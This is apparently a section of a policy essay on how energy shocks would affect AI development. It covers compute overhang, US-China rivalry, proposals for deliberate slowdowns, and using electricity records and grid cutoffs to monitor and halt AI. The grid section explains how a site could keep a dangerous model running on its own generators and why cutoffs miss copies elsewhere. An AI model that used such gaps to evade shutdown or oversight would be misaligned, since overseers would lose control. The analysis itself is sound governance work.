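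Suppose late connections have left the world with 28% less computing than it would have had, as in the scenario in the last section. If all the missing sites opened on the same day, computing would jump by 39%. But utilities connect sites one by one as lines and transformers become ready, so the catch-up would probably take many months. A fuel shortage could end more suddenly, since a data centre that has run out of gas can restart soon after deliveries resume.

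If chip factories stop instead, no chips pile up. Developers could finish their buildings and power connections in the meantime, which would help them put later chips to use sooner. But the factories could make up the lost production only if they had spare capacity.

Expensive electricity creates almost no overhang. AI Impacts notes that the worry about overhang doesn't apply when a slowdown comes from a higher cost of computing, because companies can't suddenly afford much more of it. If electricity later became cheaper, they would buy somewhat more computing, but electricity is too small a part of the total cost for this to matter much.

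A fall in investment is harder to judge. If investors returned suddenly, AI companies could expand quickly as long as they could get chips. But in a long slump, chipmakers would sell less and learn less from production, so chips would improve more slowly. felipecalerof calls this "overhang decay", and adds that AI companies already want more computing power than they can get. A modest fall in demand would therefore leave few chips idle.

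Another kind of overhang arises because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to a comment on the AI Impacts article, GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 GPUs to train but can run on about eight. On those figures, the training chips could then run 1,250 copies. If a model that capable were dangerous, an energy shortage would at least limit, while it lasted, how many copies could run at once.

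### Does overhang justify going faster?

Some people conclude from the overhang argument that AI should advance as fast as available chips allow, so that society can adapt in small steps. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this for two main reasons.

AI may have thresholds, so that a steady rise in computing doesn't produce steady effects. For example, an AI that needed much of the world's computing might discover algorithms that soon allowed a thousand smarter-than-human AIs to run on the same chips. Exposing people to ever more capable AIs also doesn't teach anyone how to align them. Alignment takes time however many people work on it, because each step depends on the one before.

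The website also points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. More hardware makes any future overhang larger, so OpenAI's actions did not fit the argument well.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to race on purpose, but overhang could still do harm. If thresholds exist, a burst of progress after a shortage could take companies past one before they had tested their models properly. An energy shock that ended suddenly would then be more dangerous than the simple catch-up model implies.

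### Who would fall behind?

A delay is less useful if it slows only some developers, because the others may reach dangerous capabilities first. Energy supplies differ so much between countries that a shock would rarely affect them all equally.

| Region | Electricity for AI | Computing | Main energy risk to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cheap gas, but thin reserves and slow connections | About 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 | Late connections |
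| China | Large reserves | Short of advanced chips | Small, because chips run short first |
| European Union | Expensive, with crowded grids in some countries | Less than 5% | High gas prices |
| Gulf states | Plentiful and quick to connect | Small so far | War |

The best-known comparison of American and Chinese electricity is *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025). David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told Roytburg that China's reserve margin had never fallen below 80–100%, compared with about 15% on a typical American grid. China's electricity demand grows each year by more than Germany's entire annual consumption. Fishman said China treats data centres as a convenient way to use spare supply, and could run idle coal plants if demand grew faster than expected.

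These figures come largely from one expert and date from August 2025. The gap in usable capacity is probably smaller than the gap in margins, because China has built a lot of wind and solar power that can't be counted on at peak times. A national average can also hide local shortages. Even so, China clearly has more room to add data centres than the United States.

That room is of limited use without chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that democracies still had a substantial lead in computing. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from export controls, but others also judge that China is short of chips and the United States is short of power.

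Nearly every plausible energy shock would therefore slow American AI more than Chinese AI. Delays in connecting American data centers to the grid clearly would. A stoppage of chip production in Taiwan probably would too, because export controls already keep many of the most advanced chips out of China, so Chinese developers have fewer to lose.

The lead would shrink by no more than the length of the American delay. Losing 18 weeks would matter a great deal if the lead were a few months, but much less if it were two years. Carlsmith considers a more extreme case, in which the leader stops completely. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years.

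A smaller lead could hurt safety even if the leader stayed ahead. Carlsmith describes "burning a lead", in which a developer that is, for example, six months ahead uses those months for safety work without falling behind. An energy shock that shrank the lead would use up those months whether or not the developer did any safety work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so catastrophic accidents would be more likely if those governments led the AI race.

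But assuming that China will race regardless can make a race more likely. In an example from Carlsmith, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country then has good reason to go slowly if it expects the other to do the same. An energy shock slows one country without assuring it that the other will slow down too.

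American delays would also push construction abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank ten countries, not including China, by how much a new data centre would be worth there. The United States comes second, but an extra year's delay would drop it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The Emirates would fall to sixth if a long war delayed projects there by a year and raised building and insurance costs. Building abroad would recover some of the lost computing capacity, but frontier models might then be easier to steal or attack, depending on the country.

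A shock would also change companies' relative positions. The leading developers can still outbid others for computing power, but Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share of the world's total within a few years. A shortage would then hit the leaders harder, and smaller developers might catch up. AI Impacts warns that restrictions on the leaders can also let others catch up, so anyone trying to coordinate a slowdown would have to deal with more companies at the frontier.

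### Slowing down on purpose

By late 2026, leading AI companies were asking for ways to slow down. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Under Amodei's September plan, each company would first give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, after which governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

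OpenAI has made several similar proposals. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI has also asked for shared standards for when development should slow or stop. In November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

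Pachocki's plan shows most clearly how a chosen slowdown differs from an accidental one. As Kaplan explains it, each company would adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The slowdown would therefore last until safety research reached a milestone, whereas one caused by a power shortage would end once enough power was available, even if nobody had learned to control the models.

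A deliberate slowdown can also exempt the most useful work. Carlsmith wants any system of restraint to let safety research continue and to include a way to approve the next step in AI development once it is safe enough. felipecalerof would cap the computing that each company uses for research and development, with a rising tax on amounts just below the cap. A separate limit on single training runs would stop companies from putting their whole allowance into one very large model. Under this proposal, people could keep using existing AI.

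felipecalerof opposes bans on new data centres because they restrict everyday uses, and scientific systems such as AlphaFold, as much as frontier research. An energy shock is just as blunt. It may even affect everyday uses more, because frontier companies can protect their research by giving customers less computing.

Slowdown limits written by the leading AI company might protect its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed that the industry slow down. The leading company doesn't set the terms of an energy shock, but a shock favours companies with money and secure power, which aren't necessarily the most careful ones.

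Limits based on pretraining loss would also miss improvements from reinforcement learning. Carlsmith thinks countries could verify international limits on computing well enough for at least a few years, but probably not for decades, because algorithm research is much easier to hide than a data centre.

People can support a deliberate slowdown without wanting electricity to be scarce. IFP recommends that the US government prepare ways to verify an agreement with China and that Congress ensure developers can build data centres in America. These aims are compatible because a country with plenty of electricity can still decide to slow down, and it has more to offer in negotiations.

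A shortage might make an agreement easier to reach, since companies lose little by accepting limits they can't exceed anyway. But those limits would have no effect until the power returned, which is when companies would be most tempted to abandon them.

### Could the power grid help govern AI?

Some people who work on AI safety want to monitor AI through the electricity system, because a gigawatt data centre is much harder to hide than a computer program. A developer asking for a large grid connection would have to say what the site will compute and for whom. Inspectors would check the answers, and the utility could refuse or limit supply if any were false. In an emergency, the government could order the site to shut down.

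Parts of this already exist for other purposes. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, has a special rate for cryptocurrency miners. It can cut their power use to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. The European Union requires data centres with more than 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use every year.

Electricity records would put an upper limit on how much computing a site has done:

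largest possible computation = electricity used ÷ electricity needed per operation

A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 100 GWh on H100 chips. A site with similar chips that used only 10 GWh in a year can't have done much more than 10^25 operations, so inspectors could rule out a secret frontier run there. Newer chips could do more operations with the same electricity, so inspectors would need to know which chips a site had.

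Electricity records are of very little use for detecting training at large sites. A 1 GW data centre can use 8,760 GWh in a year, enough for nearly 90 such training runs, and its meter can't show whether it did one or none. Inspectors would need records from the chips or the company to tell training from ordinary use.

Cutting grid power also may not stop a dangerous model right away, because a site can switch to its own generators, as many in northern Virginia did in July 2026. Diesel generators could keep the model running for a day or two, and gas turbines could run it for as long as they had gas. A shutdown order would have to cover the generators and their fuel as well as the grid connection. It could interrupt hospital or banking services that run in the same building, and it wouldn't stop copies of the model elsewhere.

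Energy records are still worth collecting to supplement chip tracking. Utilities already study every large connection, so asking a few more questions would add little burden if it didn't lengthen the wait for a connection. The records would be most useful for checking an international agreement, because inspectors could compare a country's declared data centres with where its electricity goes.

### Which energy shocks would help?

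The table gives a rough judgement of each kind of shock, assuming that countries have no agreement to limit AI.

| Shock | Overhang | Effect on rivalry | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late American grid connections | Moderate if chips pile up | China gains ground | Slightly bad |
| Fuel shortage at Taiwan's chip factories | Small | American companies slow together, Chinese ones less | Could be good, unless it comes with a war |
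| Higher electricity prices | Almost none | Little change | Negligible |
| Fall in investment | Depends on how quickly money returns | Weaker companies drop out | Unclear, since safety budgets may shrink too |

An energy shortage in Taiwan has the best chance of helping safety, because it would slow most frontier companies at once and leave few chips idle. But one of the most likely causes is a blockade by China, which would make cooperation between the US and China on AI nearly impossible and could push both governments to develop military AI faster.

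Delays in connecting American data centers to the grid could help safety under different conditions. If the United States and China had already agreed to go slowly, a delay in one country would cause less alarm. A large American lead would also make the delay safer, as long as companies kept up their safety research. The worst case is a power shortage that ends just before AI becomes dangerous, when companies have warehouses full of chips and are rushing to catch up.

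Governments can make a slowdown more likely to help safety even after an energy shock has started. They could reserve some computing power for safety researchers while it is scarce, and require extra testing of models that companies train soon after supply recovers.
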